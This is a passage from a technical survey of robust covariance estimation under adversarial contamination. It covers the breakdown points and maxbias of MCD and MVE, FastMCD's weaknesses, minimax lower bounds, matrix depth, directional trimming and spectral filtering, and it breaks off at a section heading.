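1. An initial estimator with a high breakdown point supplies a centre and a shape, meaning a scatter matrix scaled to determinant one.
2. A robust loss ρ₀ applied to the resulting distances fixes the overall scale σ.
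3. With σ held fixed, the analyst looks for a centre and shape that lower the average of a second loss ρ₁, which treats clean Gaussian data more efficiently.

The third stage cannot undo the robustness of the first two. Relative to its maximum, ρ₁ may not exceed ρ₀ at any distance, and the final fit may not have a larger average loss than the initial one. At most a share r of the points can therefore lie beyond the cutoff of ρ₁, where r is now the average of ρ₀ that the second stage imposes, divided by the maximum of ρ₀. Lopuhaä's theorem turns this into a bound. If ε₀* is the breakdown point of the initial estimator and κ is the largest number of clean points on one hyperplane, the final breakdown point is at least

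$$\min\Big\{\varepsilon_0^*,\ \frac{\lceil nr\rceil}{n},\ \frac{\lceil n-nr\rceil-\kappa}{n}\Big\}.$$

The theorem covers covariance matrices with a prescribed structure, where a few parameters determine all the entries, such as those of repeated measurements on the same patient. When the covariance is unstructured, the data are in general position and r is chosen suitably, the bound equals the Davies ceiling.

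Werner Stahel and David Donoho independently proposed an older estimator, a weighted mean and covariance that gives outlying points little weight instead of searching for a subset. It projects the data onto every direction and, in each one, divides a point's distance from the median by the median absolute deviation. The point's outlyingness is the largest of these values. Maronna and Yohai (1995), in *The Behavior of the Stahel-Donoho Robust Multivariate Estimator*, report a high breakdown point in every dimension and the usual n^(−1/2) convergence rate.

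### Large shifts far below the breakdown point

An estimator's breakdown point does not fully describe its robustness, as Zuo, Cui and Young point out. Much of the missing information is in the maxbias curve, which gives the worst shift in the estimate at each poisoned fraction. Croux and Haesbroeck (2001) derived such curves for the one-dimensional MCD and MVE in *Maxbias curves of robust scale estimators based on subranges*. They treat upward and downward shifts separately because distant poison inflates the estimate and poison at the centre deflates it.

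The table gives the largest rise and fall of the estimated variance under Huber contamination, as a percentage of its clean value. For Gaussian data, these values follow directly from the definitions. Distant poison raises the estimate because all h points in the MCD subset must then come from the clean data, including points farther from the centre. Poison at the centre lowers it by taking up places in the subset without adding spread.

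| Poisoned fraction ε | MCD, h = n/2 | MCD, h = 0.75n | MVE, h = n/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +12, −20 | +15, −11 | +13, −12 |
| 10% | +26, −38 | +33, −21 | +29, −24 |
| 20% | +65, −68 | +95, −41 | +73, −47 |

The larger subset does somewhat worse against distant poison but much better against central poison, and it is more accurate on clean data. Croux and Haesbroeck recommend the MCD with a 25% breakdown point for practical use.

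The choice of h matters more in the plane, because the adversary can also change the shape of the estimate. In the running example with h = n/2, the adversary splits its poison equally between (0, 1.45) and (0, −1.45). About 15% of the clean points lie farther out along the second axis, so these positions are not unusual. Once the poison reaches about 4.3% of the data, the subset with the smallest determinant includes it, and the second axis becomes the first principal component. Spherical PCA and Tyler's estimator, whose breakdown points are no higher, resist up to 25% poison on the same data. With h = 0.75n, the adversary needs about 9.6%, placed near (0, ±2.1).

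The reweighting step repairs this particular damage. At the 4.3% attack, the raw estimate is round, but its cutoff circle keeps nearly all the clean points, so after reweighting the first axis again has the larger variance, by a ratio of almost 3 to 1.

### Growth with the dimension

The MCD subset is chosen only by its determinant, so in many dimensions an adversary can offset a large variance in one direction with small reductions in the others. Suppose the clean data are spherical Gaussian and the poison lies on one line through the centre, half on each side. With h = n/2 and ε = 10%, the poison makes up a fifth of any subset that contains all of it. It has no variance in the other p − 1 directions, so including it cuts the variance there to at most 80% of that in the best clean subset. The determinant can then stay below that of the best clean subset even if the variance along the line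 rises by a factor of 0.8^(−(p−1)), which is 7.5 at p = 10. The actual factor is larger, because the subset now needs fewer clean points and can use the most central ones. The table gives the raw MCD's estimate of the variance along the poisoned line, where the true value is 1, when the adversary places the poison at the distance that inflates the estimate most.

| Poisoned fraction ε | p = 5 | p = 10 | p = 20 |
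|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 10% | 7 | 24 | 290 |
| 20% | 58 | 1,100 | 340,000 |

All these values are finite, as the MCD's breakdown point of nearly 50% guarantees. At p = 10 and 5% poison, the MCD inflates the variance along the line to about six times that of the other directions. Tyler's estimator, with a breakdown point of only 10%, inflates it to at most 2.7 times. *Minimax Bias-Robust Estimation of the Dispersion Matrix of a Multivariate Distribution* (Adrover, 1998) proves that Tyler's estimator has the smallest maximum bias of all M-estimators of scatter when the centre is known. Reweighting does not correct the MCD's bias here. At p = 10 and 10% poison, the poisoned points have a squared robust distance of about 3, far below the cutoff of 20.5, so reweighting keeps them and the reweighted variance is still roughly nine times too large.

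Adrover and Yohai (2002), in *Projection estimates of multivariate location*, show that for Gaussian data the maximum bias of the location estimates from the MCD, the MVE and the Stahel–Donoho method also grows with p. A single cluster of 10% poison can move the MCD's centre by about 2 standard deviations at p = 10 and about 7 at p = 20. The paper compares these estimates with the projection median, the point whose largest outlyingness over all directions is smallest. For spherical distributions, the projection median's maximum bias does not depend on p and is about twice that of the ordinary median in one dimension, which comes to about 0.13, 0.28 and 0.64 standard deviations at 5%, 10% and 20% poison.

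Projections can also be used to estimate scatter. Maronna, Stahel and Yohai (1992), in *Bias-robust estimators of multivariate scatter based on projections*, fit a matrix to a robust measure of spread along every direction. In any dimension, the resulting estimator's breakdown point is at least that of the one-dimensional measure, and its bias was much lower than the MVE's when the poison was placed at a single point. Van Aelst and Rousseeuw rate the MVE's maximum bias as generally low, and favourable compared with that of the MCD and the Stahel–Donoho estimator. These assessments differ partly because they compare the MVE with different estimators.

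### When the chosen subset changes

Moving a few points can completely change the matrix that attains the smallest determinant, even though the determinant itself varies little. For example, suppose 1,000 points in the plane form two distant clusters. The first has 501 points with variances 4 and 1 along the two axes, and the second has 499 points with variances 1 and 4. With h = 501, the MCD returns the shape of the first cluster. If the adversary moves two points from the first cluster into the second, the MCD switches to the second. The estimated covariance moves by 3 in operator norm, even before rescaling, and the first principal component turns by 90°. Two points are 0.2% of the data, so a Lipschitz constant for this data set would have to be at least 1,500.

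Such jumps can occur even when the data have a single peak, once some poison is present. In the running example at 4.3% poison, two quite different subsets have equal determinants, one with all the poison and one with none. If the adversary moves its points slightly outward, the MCD drops them and the ratio of the estimated variances jumps from 1 to 4.

Any Lipschitz bound for the MCD therefore needs a margin in the clean data, meaning that every subset whose covariance differs much from that of the best subset must have a clearly larger determinant. Hubert and colleagues report that the MCD's influence function is bounded at Gaussian data, and that distant poison has no effect on the off-diagonal entries. But the influence function describes only the limit of vanishing poison, before any competing subset comes close to the best one, so it does not show whether the margin exists. For the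 MVE, Davies (1992), in *The Asymptotics of Rousseeuw Minimum Volume Ellipsoid Estimator*, proves a local Hölder condition of order one half, which bounds the shift by a multiple of the square root of the perturbation. Cutting the perturbation to a hundredth then reduces the bound only to a tenth, whereas a Lipschitz bound would fall to a hundredth.

### What computers actually compute

The guarantees so far all concern the exact minimum. Trying every subset to find it is infeasible, since 100 points have about 10²⁹ subsets of size 50. The best subset consists of the points inside some ellipsoid, so a search can be limited to subsets that ellipsoids cut out. Their number grows no faster than about n^(p(p+3)/2), but that is n⁶⁵ at p = 10. When the dimension is not fixed, the problem is NP-hard, because an exact algorithm would have to detect whether any hyperplane contains h of the n points,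 in which case the determinant is zero.

FastMCD, which Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen published in 1999, is the usual way to approximate the MCD. Its core, the concentration step, starts from a subset H₁ with mean μ₁ and covariance S₁. It computes the Mahalanobis distance of all n points from μ₁ under S₁ and takes the h nearest as the new subset H₂, with covariance S₂. The squared distances average exactly p over H₁, so they average at most p over H₂, which implies tr(S₁⁻¹S₂) ≤ p. The eigenvalues of S₁⁻¹S₂ therefore have an arithmetic mean of at most 1. Their geometric mean can be no larger, so det S₂ ≤ det S₁.

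Repeating the concentration step leads to a subset that no longer changes, but it may not be the best one. FastMCD therefore starts from many random sets of p + 1 points, applies two concentration steps to each, and continues with the ten best results until they stop changing. The starting sets are small because a small random set is more likely to contain no poisoned points.

A random start is clean with probability about (1 − ε)^(p+1), which falls quickly with the dimension p. At 40% poison and p = 20, this is 0.0022%, and 3,000 starts would include a clean one only about 6% of the time. For a 99% chance of at least one clean start, the algorithm would need about 210,000 starts, and at p = 50 nearly a trillion.

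Concentration steps can fail to remove poisoned points from a bad starting subset. If a cluster of poisoned points makes up a share f of the current subset, its squared Mahalanobis distance from the subset's mean approaches (1 − f)/f as the cluster moves away, because the cluster inflates the covariance used to compute that distance. At f = 0.4 this limit is 1.5, while clean points in 20 dimensions typically have values around 20 or more, so the step keeps the cluster however far away it lies.

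Hawkins and Olive argued that the algorithms used in practice may lack the breakdown point proved for the exact estimator. The standard MVE algorithm is the clearest example. It examines only ellipsoids determined by its random starts, 3,000 by default. An adversary who can predict the starts can make every candidate ellipsoid arbitrarily large by corrupting one point in each. The breakdown point for n data points is therefore at most 3,000/n, or 0.3% for a million points, and with a fixed number of starts it tends to zero as the data set grows.

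Van Aelst and Rousseeuw state that the algorithm has the same breakdown point as the exact MVE if it tries all subsets of p + 1 points. They concede that this is infeasible, but note that computers can try many subsets quickly. On the Philips data, 30,000 starts took less than nine seconds. At p = 9 with 40% of the data poisoned, about 180 of those starts would contain no poisoned points, so in low dimensions an adversary who cannot predict the draws poses little practical risk.

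The deterministic MCD is a newer algorithm that avoids random draws. *RobPy* (2024), a Python package for robust statistics, implements it by starting from six preliminary scatter estimates and applying concentration steps to each until convergence. This is faster, but a replacement adversary knows all six starting estimates in advance and has to mislead only those.

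## Matrix depth and trimming: the smallest error any estimator can guarantee

The MCD keeps its estimate finite until the adversary controls nearly half the data, but in 20 dimensions, poisoning 10% of the data can inflate one of its estimated variances 290-fold. Several estimators guarantee far smaller errors, though no estimator can guarantee zero error because an adversary can make samples from two different clean distributions look alike.

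### The error no estimator can avoid

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For densities f and g, it is the area between the curves over the region where g is higher. Suppose this area equals ε/(1 − ε) and an adversary mixes poison into data from f. It places the poison only where g is higher, in proportion to the difference, which raises the density there to that of g. An adversary who starts from g can fill the region where f is higher in the same way. With N_f and N_g for the two poison distributions, both arrive at the same mixture:

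$$(1-\varepsilon)f+\varepsilon N_f=(1-\varepsilon)\max(f,g)=(1-\varepsilon)g+\varepsilon N_g .$$

An estimator cannot distinguish the two cases, however many points it receives. Its answer cannot be close to both true covariances, so in at least one case its error is half the distance between them or more.

Suppose two one-dimensional Gaussians have mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 1 + δ, with δ small. Their densities cross near −1 and 1, and the wider one has about 2φ(1)δ ≈ 0.48δ more probability outside those points, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Poisoning a fraction ε of the data can make the two indistinguishable if this difference is at most ε/(1 − ε). With 1% poison, that limit is 0.0101, so δ can be about 0.021. The variances are then 1 and 1.042, and no estimator can guarantee an error below half the gap between them, which is about 2.1% of the variance.

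A replacement adversary roughly doubles this. It only needs to make both samples look like draws from the average of f and g, which is half as far from each as f and g are from each other. With 1% of the points it can hide a 4.1% difference in standard deviation, so no estimate of the standard deviation can guarantee an error below about 2.1%. The median of absolute values is close to this limit, since the same adversary can move it by 2.3%.

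The unavoidable error from poisoning does not grow with the dimension. If two p-dimensional Gaussians are within ε/(1 − ε) of each other in total variation distance, so are their projections onto any line. At 1% poison, their variances along every line therefore differ by at most 4.2%, and their covariances by at most 4.2% of the operator norm. For the mixture model, Chen and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the minimax error, which is the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve. Up to a constant factor, the minimax error under poisoning is at least the larger of the minimax error on clean data and the greatest distance between parameters whose distributions are within ε/(1 − ε) of each other.

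The same reasoning limits how well anyone can find a principal component. In the running example, compare the clean Gaussian with a copy rotated by an angle θ. In coordinates along the line halfway between their first components and the line perpendicular to it, the two differ only in the sign of their correlation ρ. The densities are equal on those two lines, and the total variation distance is

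$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho,\qquad \rho=\frac{1.5\sin\theta}{\sqrt{4+2.25\sin^2\theta}} .$$

Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives the largest rotation the adversary can hide, and no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than half that rotation. The table compares this limit, for large samples, with the rotations that mixed-in poison can cause in two earlier estimators.

| Poisoned fraction ε | Limit for any estimator | Tyler | Spherical PCA |
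|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2° | 4.0° | 4.5° |
| 10% | 6.8° | 8.7° | 9.7° |
| 20% | 17° | 23° | 24° |
| 25% | 25° | flips | flips |

At 29% the limit reaches 45°, because the data could equally well come from a distribution whose first component is the second axis. Tyler's estimator and spherical PCA therefore leave little room for improvement in two dimensions. Their errors become large in higher dimensions, although the limit stays the same.

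### Matrix depth

For centred Gaussian data with variance σ², the median of the squared values is βσ², where β ≈ 0.455 is the square of the 75% quantile of a standard Gaussian. Dividing the sample median by β gives a robust estimate of the variance. Chen and colleagues extend this to matrices by looking for one matrix that gives an approximate median of the squared projections of the data in every direction.

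For a candidate matrix Γ and a direction u, count the share of points with (uᵀx)² at most uᵀΓu and the share with (uᵀx)² at least uᵀΓu. The smaller share measures how central Γ is in that direction, and its value in the worst direction is the matrix depth:

$$D(\Gamma)=\min_{\|u\|=1}\ \min\Big\{\tfrac1n\#\{i:(u^\top x_i)^2\le u^\top\Gamma u\},\ \tfrac1n\#\{i:(u^\top x_i)^2\ge u^\top\Gamma u\}\Big\}.$$

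The estimate is the deepest matrix divided by β. In a large clean Gaussian sample, βΣ has a depth of about one half, the maximum possible. In the running example, β times the identity has a depth of 0.26, because only 26% of the points have a squared first coordinate below β. The estimator is affine equivariant, since a linear change of the data changes both sides of each inequality in the same way.

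A counting argument limits what poison can do. Suppose m of the n points are poisoned. In every direction, βΣ has about (n − m)/2 clean points on each side. The deepest matrix for the poisoned data is at least as deep as βΣ, so it has at least (n − m)/2 points on each side, of which at most m are poisoned. The share of the clean points on each side is therefore at least

$$\frac12-\frac{m}{n-m}=\frac12-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

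This confines the estimate in every direction to a range of quantiles of the clean data. For Gaussian data and large samples, the variance can deviate from the truth by at most these percentages, whatever the dimension:

| Poisoned fraction ε | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 22% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 63% |
| 20% | 78% | 191% |

The range becomes unbounded at ε = 1/3, so matrix depth has a breakdown point of at least one third in large samples. The MCD has a higher breakdown point, but matrix depth gives a much tighter guarantee when ε is small and the dimension is high. Tyler's estimator breaks down when 1% of the data is poisoned at p = 100.

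For finite samples, Chen and colleagues assume ε < 1/5 and a bound on the largest eigenvalue of Σ that does not grow with p or n. Write Σ̂ for the estimate, and let γ be any positive number below 1/2 for which n exceeds a constant multiple of p + log(1/γ). Then, with probability at least 1 − 2γ,

$$\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|^2\le C\left(\max\Big\{\frac pn,\ \varepsilon^2\Big\}+\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{n}\right).$$

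They also prove that no estimator can guarantee a squared error of smaller order than max{p/n, ε²}, so the smallest guaranteed error is of order √(p/n) or ε, whichever is larger. Poisoning affects the rate only when ε exceeds √(p/n), which means more than about √(np) poisoned points. With n = 10,000 and p = 100, this threshold is on the order of 1,000 points, although the constants in the theorem could change it considerably.

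An estimator must consider all directions together to achieve this rate. Chen and colleagues show that estimating the mean of p measurements by taking the median of each one separately gives a squared error of order p·max{1/n, ε²}, so the poison term, pε², grows with the dimension. Tukey's median, the analogue of matrix depth for the mean, achieves a squared error of order max{p/n, ε²}.

Heavy tails do not harm matrix depth if the clean data are elliptical. Chen and colleagues obtain the same rate for the scatter matrix of t, Laplace and Cauchy distributions as for the Gaussian, even though the Cauchy distribution has no finite mean. They require enough probability near the median in each direction, because otherwise a small fraction of poisoned data could move the median a long way. The constant β, however, depends on the distribution. An analyst who uses the Gaussian β on one-dimensional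 Laplace data with variance 2 would estimate the variance as about 1.06, even without poisoned data.

When the centre is unknown, the analyst can apply the same definition to the differences between pairs of points, divided by √2. If the covariance has a known structure, restricting the candidates and the directions reduces the sampling error. For example, if the measurements have a natural order and those more than k places apart are uncorrelated, the sampling term falls from p/n to (k + log p)/n, but the poison term remains ε². At p = 1,000, k = 5 and n = 10,000, the poison term exceeds the sampling term at about 3% poison instead of 32%, again ignoring constants.

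The error in the principal subspace depends on the eigenvalue gap, as in the Davis–Kahan theorem. Chen and colleagues study covariances with a few strong components, each adding a variance of at least λ to a background of 1, so the eigenvalue gap is at least λ. When these components involve only a few measurements, poisoning adds an error of order ε/λ to the estimated principal subspace, and no estimator can do better. Earlier bounds also varied inversely with the gap, but their numerators grew with the dimension.

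Chen and colleagues also connect these error rates with the breakdown point. Their δ-breakdown point, which closely resembles the threshold breakdown point of Ke and Avella Medina, is the smallest poisoned fraction that can move the estimate by more than δ with some fixed probability. Poison moves the estimate by at most the sum of the errors with and without it, so an error bound of order δ at poisoned fraction ε implies a δ-breakdown point of at least ε, up to a constant factor in δ.

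The estimator is hard to compute. Finding the depth of even one candidate means searching all directions for the worst one, and the number of points counted changes in jumps as the direction turns. A brute-force search would face up to about n^(p−1) cases, or 10²⁷ for 1,000 points in ten dimensions. Chen and colleagues provide an approximate algorithm and consider the method practical up to about p = 10. They left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm attains the same rate.

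### How the tails of the clean data set the price

Matrix depth reaches an error proportional to ε because the shape of an elliptical distribution is known. An analyst can use the middle of a Gaussian sample to infer how much variance lies in the tails. If the shape is unknown, the analyst cannot tell whether an adversary has deleted the tails.

The amount of variance at stake follows from integration by parts. The standard Gaussian density satisfies φ′(x) = −xφ(x), so the variance contributed by points farther than t from the centre is

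$$2\int_t^\infty x^2\varphi(x)\,dx=2t\,\varphi(t)+P(|x|>t).$$

For the largest 1% of the points, t is 2.576 and φ(t) is 0.01446, so the formula gives 0.0745 + 0.01. These points account for about 8.5% of the variance, and the largest 0.1% account for 1.27%.

Setting the largest 1% of a standard Gaussian's values, in absolute value, to zero lowers its variance from 1 to 0.915. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1%. If the clean data could come from either, no estimator can guarantee an error below 4.2%, twice the limit for data known to be Gaussian.

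Heavier tails raise the limit further. Suppose one distribution takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, and a second is the same except that a share ε of the probability is at ±ε^(−1/4), which is ±3.16 for ε = 1%. The second distribution's variance is larger by √ε − ε, but its fourth moment is still below 2, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian. The next table gives the resulting lower limits on the error for each kind of data, as a percentage of a variance of about 1.

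| Poisoned fraction ε | Known to be Gaussian | Tails no heavier than Gaussian | Only the fourth moment bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.63% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.021% | 0.085% | 0.50% |

Hölder's inequality shows that these examples have the right order. Let x be the projection of a clean point onto some direction, with mean zero and variance σ². Assume that for some q ≥ 4 its qth moment satisfies (E|x|^q)^(1/q) ≤ B_q σ. Then any event A of probability ε contributes at most

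$$E\big[x^2\mathbf 1_A\big]\le\big(E|x|^q\big)^{2/q}\,\varepsilon^{1-2/q}\le B_q^2\,\sigma^2\,\varepsilon^{1-2/q}$$

to the variance. With four moments the exponent is 1/2, so the bound is of order √ε. With eight it is 3/4, and it approaches 1 as q grows. For tails as light as a Gaussian's, B_q² grows in proportion to q. Choosing q = log(1/ε), where log is the natural logarithm, turns the bound into a constant times ε log(1/ε).

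Only the bound for known Gaussian or elliptical shapes is proportional to ε. For data known to be Gaussian, the limit in the table divided by ε is 2.1 in every row. As ε shrinks, this ratio rises from 4.2 to 8.5 for data whose tails are only known to be as light as a Gaussian's, and from 4.5 to 50 for data with a bounded fourth moment. In these two cases the ratio grows without limit as ε goes to zero, so no constant L keeps the error due to poison at or below Lε for all clean distributions of that kind.

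The smallest nonzero amount of poison in a data set of n points is one point, so ε is at least 1/n. This gives √ε ≤ √n·ε and ε log(1/ε) ≤ ε log n. With 10,000 points, √n is 100 and log n is about 9.2, so a logarithmic factor is a modest loss in practice, while a square root is a serious one. Even a rate proportional to ε gives no Lipschitz bound on the shift, because the sampling error remains. Bounding the shift requires a separate argument from the theory of differential privacy.

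### Trimming in every direction

Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Covariance estimation*, attain these moment-based rates with an estimator that drops the assumption of an elliptical shape. They assume that the clean data have mean zero and satisfy the moment condition above in every direction, with the same constant B_q. Their bound depends on the effective rank r, the trace of Σ divided by its operator norm. The running example has r = 5/4. If one measurement among 100 has variance 100 and the other 99 have variance 1, r is 1.99. With n at least a constant multiple of r + log(1/γ), their estimate satisfies, with probability at least 1 − γ,

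$$\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|\le C\,\|\Sigma\|\left(\sqrt{\frac{r+\log(1/\gamma)}{n}}+B_q^2\,\varepsilon^{1-2/q}\right).$$

Each term is also provably necessary, up to constants. The bound does not depend explicitly on p, so adding measurements of negligible variance does not materially increase it.

The construction for q = 4 clips the data separately in each direction. For a fixed λ > 0, the clipped variance in direction v is the average of (vᵀx)² over the data, with any square above 1/λ counted as 1/λ. The estimate is the positive semidefinite matrix A that minimizes the largest absolute difference, over all directions v, between vᵀAv and the clipped variance. As λ goes to zero, the estimate becomes the ordinary sample covariance.

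The best λ balances the errors from clipping and poisoning. Clipping lowers the clean variance along v by at most λE(vᵀx)⁴ ≤ λB₄⁴‖Σ‖², because (vᵀx)² < λ(vᵀx)⁴ whenever (vᵀx)² > 1/λ. Poison can change a clipped variance by at most ε/λ, since each point contributes between 0 and 1/λ. The two bounds are equal at λ = √ε/(B₄²‖Σ‖), where each is B₄²‖Σ‖√ε. To allow for sampling error, Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy replace the ε under this root with ε + (r + log(1/γ))/n.

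The second bound implies that, for a fixed λ, the clipped variance in every direction obeys a Lipschitz bound with L = 1/λ, whatever the clean data, so poison changes it by at most ε/λ. In one dimension, the estimate itself obeys the same bound. In more dimensions, the estimate is a single matrix fitted to all the clipped variances, and the bound on its change under poison is 2ε/λ plus twice the discrepancy that the fit already had on clean data. A fixed λ also leaves a clipping error that does not disappear with more data. If λ shrinks with ε, that error vanishes as ε goes to 0, but L grows as 1/√ε.

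Winsorized PCA clips the length of each point, which gives weak protection in high dimensions. If 100 measurements each have variance 1, a typical point has length 10, and poisoning 1% of the data with points of that length along one axis roughly doubles the variance there. Clipping by direction can be much stricter, since a clean point rarely lies more than 3 from the centre in any given direction. For Gaussian data B₄² = √3, so at ε = 1% the formula without the sampling term gives a clipping distance of 4.2, and the poison can add at most 0.17 to the variance in any direction.

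To choose λ, the analyst needs to know ‖Σ‖ and the trace of Σ up to constant factors. Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy estimate the trace by a trimmed mean of the squared lengths of the data vectors. For the operator norm, they rescale the data until the largest clipped variance over all directions reaches a preset value, then estimate the norm from the scale required. They use separate parts of the sample for these steps and assume that the adversary does not make the parts depend on one another. This makes the adversary slightly weaker than the replacement adversary, who sees the entire sample.

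When the distribution has q > 4 moments, the exponent improves only if the cutoff adapts to each direction. The analyst first discards very long points and splits the sample in half, with n points in each half. In each direction, the analyst chooses a cutoff that a share s/2 of the first half's squared projections exceed, where s is the larger of 20ε and 560 log(2/γ)/n and γ is the failure probability. The analyst then raises the cutoff by a margin selected from the data and averages the second half's squared projections, clipped at the raised cutoff. The proof requires s < 1, which means ε below 5% and, for γ = 5%, more than 2,000 points in each half. The constant C in the bound grows without limit as q falls to 4, so the case q = 4 has its own proof.

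### Heavy tails and poison

Discarding long points, the first step of that procedure, is enough on clean data with heavy tails. Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy prove that for q > 4 the sample covariance attains the optimal rate ‖Σ‖√(r/n) on average after every point longer than (n · tr Σ · ‖Σ‖)^(1/4) is deleted. This trimming offers little protection against poison. With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions and identity covariance, the cutoff is 31.6. An adversary that puts 1% of the points just inside the cutoff along one axis raises the variance there from 1 to about 11.

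*Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2024) considers any deterministic estimator that meets an error guarantee with probability at least 9/10 when an adversary can replace up to εn of the n data points, for some constant ε below 10%. The paper shows that the estimator meets the same guarantee on clean data with probability at least 1 − exp(−cn), for some constant c > 0. If the estimator succeeds on one data set whatever the adversary does, it also succeeds on every data set that differs from it in at most εn points. A clean sample is that close to such a data set except with exponentially small probability.

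The rate of Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy reflects this connection. At q = 4, the failure probability γ enters as √(log(1/γ)/n) and the poisoned fraction ε as √ε, so a failure probability of γ adds about as much error as a poisoned fraction of log(1/γ)/n. With 10,000 points, a failure probability of one in a million adds about as much error as 0.14% poison. Cherapanamjeri and Lee also prove, for mean estimation, that optimal estimators for heavy-tailed data need not be useful against an adversary. Any general method of adapting them would first have to remove most of the outliers itself, or at least make the remaining ones harmless.

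### Gaussian data without the logarithm

For tails as light as a Gaussian's, the trimmed estimator's poison term is of order ε log(1/ε), which is optimal for that class but not for data known to be Gaussian. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians*, remove the logarithm in the Gaussian case while keeping the effective rank. The error is then of order

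$$\|\Sigma\|\left(\sqrt{\frac{r+\log(1/\gamma)}{n}}+\varepsilon\right),$$

which improves on matrix depth when r is much smaller than p.

Their proof works with sample quantiles at levels such as 1/2 + ε. A replacement adversary who controls εn points can move a sample median no farther than the clean quantiles at 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε, and in a Gaussian sample these lie within a constant multiple of ε standard deviations of the median. To control the sampling error of these quantiles in all directions at once without a dependence on the dimension p, the proof averages over random directions θ scattered around the direction v of interest. On average, the variance along θ equals the variance along v plus a term proportional to the trace of Σ. The spread of θ needed to keep this extra term below 10‖Σ‖ depends on the effective rank, not on p. The estimator relies on the rotational symmetry of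 Gaussian data, so it does not extend to the wider class that Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy treat.

### A penalized estimator that computers can handle

All these estimators search over every direction. Minsker and Wang (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Covariance Matrices*, propose an estimator that standard numerical methods can compute. It uses the pairwise differences z = (xᵢ − xⱼ)/√2, which have mean zero and covariance Σ for clean pairs, so the analyst need not know the centre. The method splits each zzᵀ into a common part S, a correction U for that pair, and a remainder. It chooses S and the corrections to keep the sum of squared remainders small while penalizing the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of S and each U. The penalty favours a low-rank S and sets the corrections to zero except for pairs with unusually large deviations.

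Minimizing over the corrections shows that this is a matrix version of Huber's method. The loss is quadratic for small deviations between zzᵀ and S and linear for large ones, so a distant pair's influence on the estimate stays constant as the pair moves farther out. As with other pairwise methods, poisoning 1% of the points contaminates about 2% of the pairs.

For clean data with tails as light as a Gaussian's, the poison adds an error in Frobenius norm of order

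$$(r+\log n)\,\varepsilon\,\|\Sigma\| .$$

This bound is proportional to ε, and the method does not need to know ε in advance. The drawback is the factor in front, which with 10,000 points is about 11 if r = 2 and about 109 if r = 100. The factor arises because the penalty on the corrections must be large enough to leave all clean pairs uncorrected, and the squared length of a clean difference is typically about r‖Σ‖. Each poisoned pair can then shift the estimate as much as the longest clean pair can, as with winsorizing. Minsker and Wang therefore describe the bound as suboptimal in general and optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the effective rank is small. Their sampling term is optimal, and it is also smaller when Σ has low rank or is close to a low-rank matrix.

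### Structured covariances in the Frobenius norm

Most of the rates above are in the operator norm. *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints* (Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov, October 2026) gives rates in the Frobenius norm for Gaussian data whose covariance belongs to a known set. The rates require that the eigenvalues lie between two positive constants, that the adversary replaces at most 1/32 of the points, and that the set is star-shaped, meaning it has a centre from which the straight line to any member stays inside the set. Correlation matrices with few nonzero entries off the diagonal, in unknown positions, form such a set around the identity, although the average of two of them may have too many nonzero entries to belong to it.

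The sampling error depends on how crowded the set is. Take a ball of radius δ around a member of the set and ask how many members inside it can be at least δ/c apart from one another, for a large constant c. The logarithm of this number, in the most crowded place, is the local metric entropy. A sample of n points can separate these candidates only if nδ² is large compared with it, up to a constant that depends on the eigenvalues. Write δ* for the radius at which it stops being able to. Leaving constants aside, and capping both bounds at the squared diameter of the set, the worst-case squared error of the best estimator lies between

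$$\max\{\varepsilon^2,\ \delta^{*2}\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max\{\varepsilon^2\log^2(1/\varepsilon),\ \delta^{*2}\}.$$

The ε² in the lower bound requires ε > 1/√n, and the upper bound requires a sample at least as large as the local metric entropy. For unstructured covariances, the entropy is of order p² and δ* is of order p/√n, the usual error of the sample covariance. For diagonal covariances, the entropy is of order p and δ* falls to √(p/n). With p = 100 and n = 10,000, knowing that the covariance is diagonal reduces the sampling error δ* from about 1 to about 0.1 but leaves the poison term unchanged.

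To attain the upper bound, Ozminkowski and colleagues build a tree of candidate matrices, with each level dividing the set more finely than the last. They then choose a path down the tree through a series of robust tests between pairs of candidates. If the mean is unknown, the analyst can use differences of disjoint pairs of observations, which at worst doubles the poisoned fraction and so lowers the permitted maximum to 1/64. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the entropy, so the construction shows that the bound can be attained but is not a practical algorithm for large matrices.

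The two bounds on the error differ by a factor of log(1/ε), which is 4.6 at 1% poison. This factor is unnecessary when data are plentiful. With enough points, the fraction of the sample in any set bounded by a quadratic surface is within about ε of the set's probability under the true Gaussian. Among Gaussians whose covariance eigenvalues lie between fixed constants, the one that best matches these fractions is within a constant multiple of ε of the truth in total variation, and its covariance is within a constant multiple of ε in Frobenius norm. But getting all these fractions this accurate takes on the order of (p/ε)² points, or about 100 million for p = 100 and ε = 1%. Whether the logarithm can also be avoided in structured problems with much smaller samples remains open.

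## Spectral filtering: fast algorithms whose error does not grow with dimension

Matrix depth and trimming in every direction keep the error from poison independent of the dimension, but they search over all directions, which takes time exponential in p. Before 2016, all known efficient algorithms for Gaussian data had an error that grew as a power of p, so they tolerated almost no poison in high dimensions. Two groups then independently found better algorithms. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gives one whose error does not depend on p for Gaussian data. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gives one that covers a wider class of distributions, with an error that grows only as √(log p).

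### The trace that poison leaves

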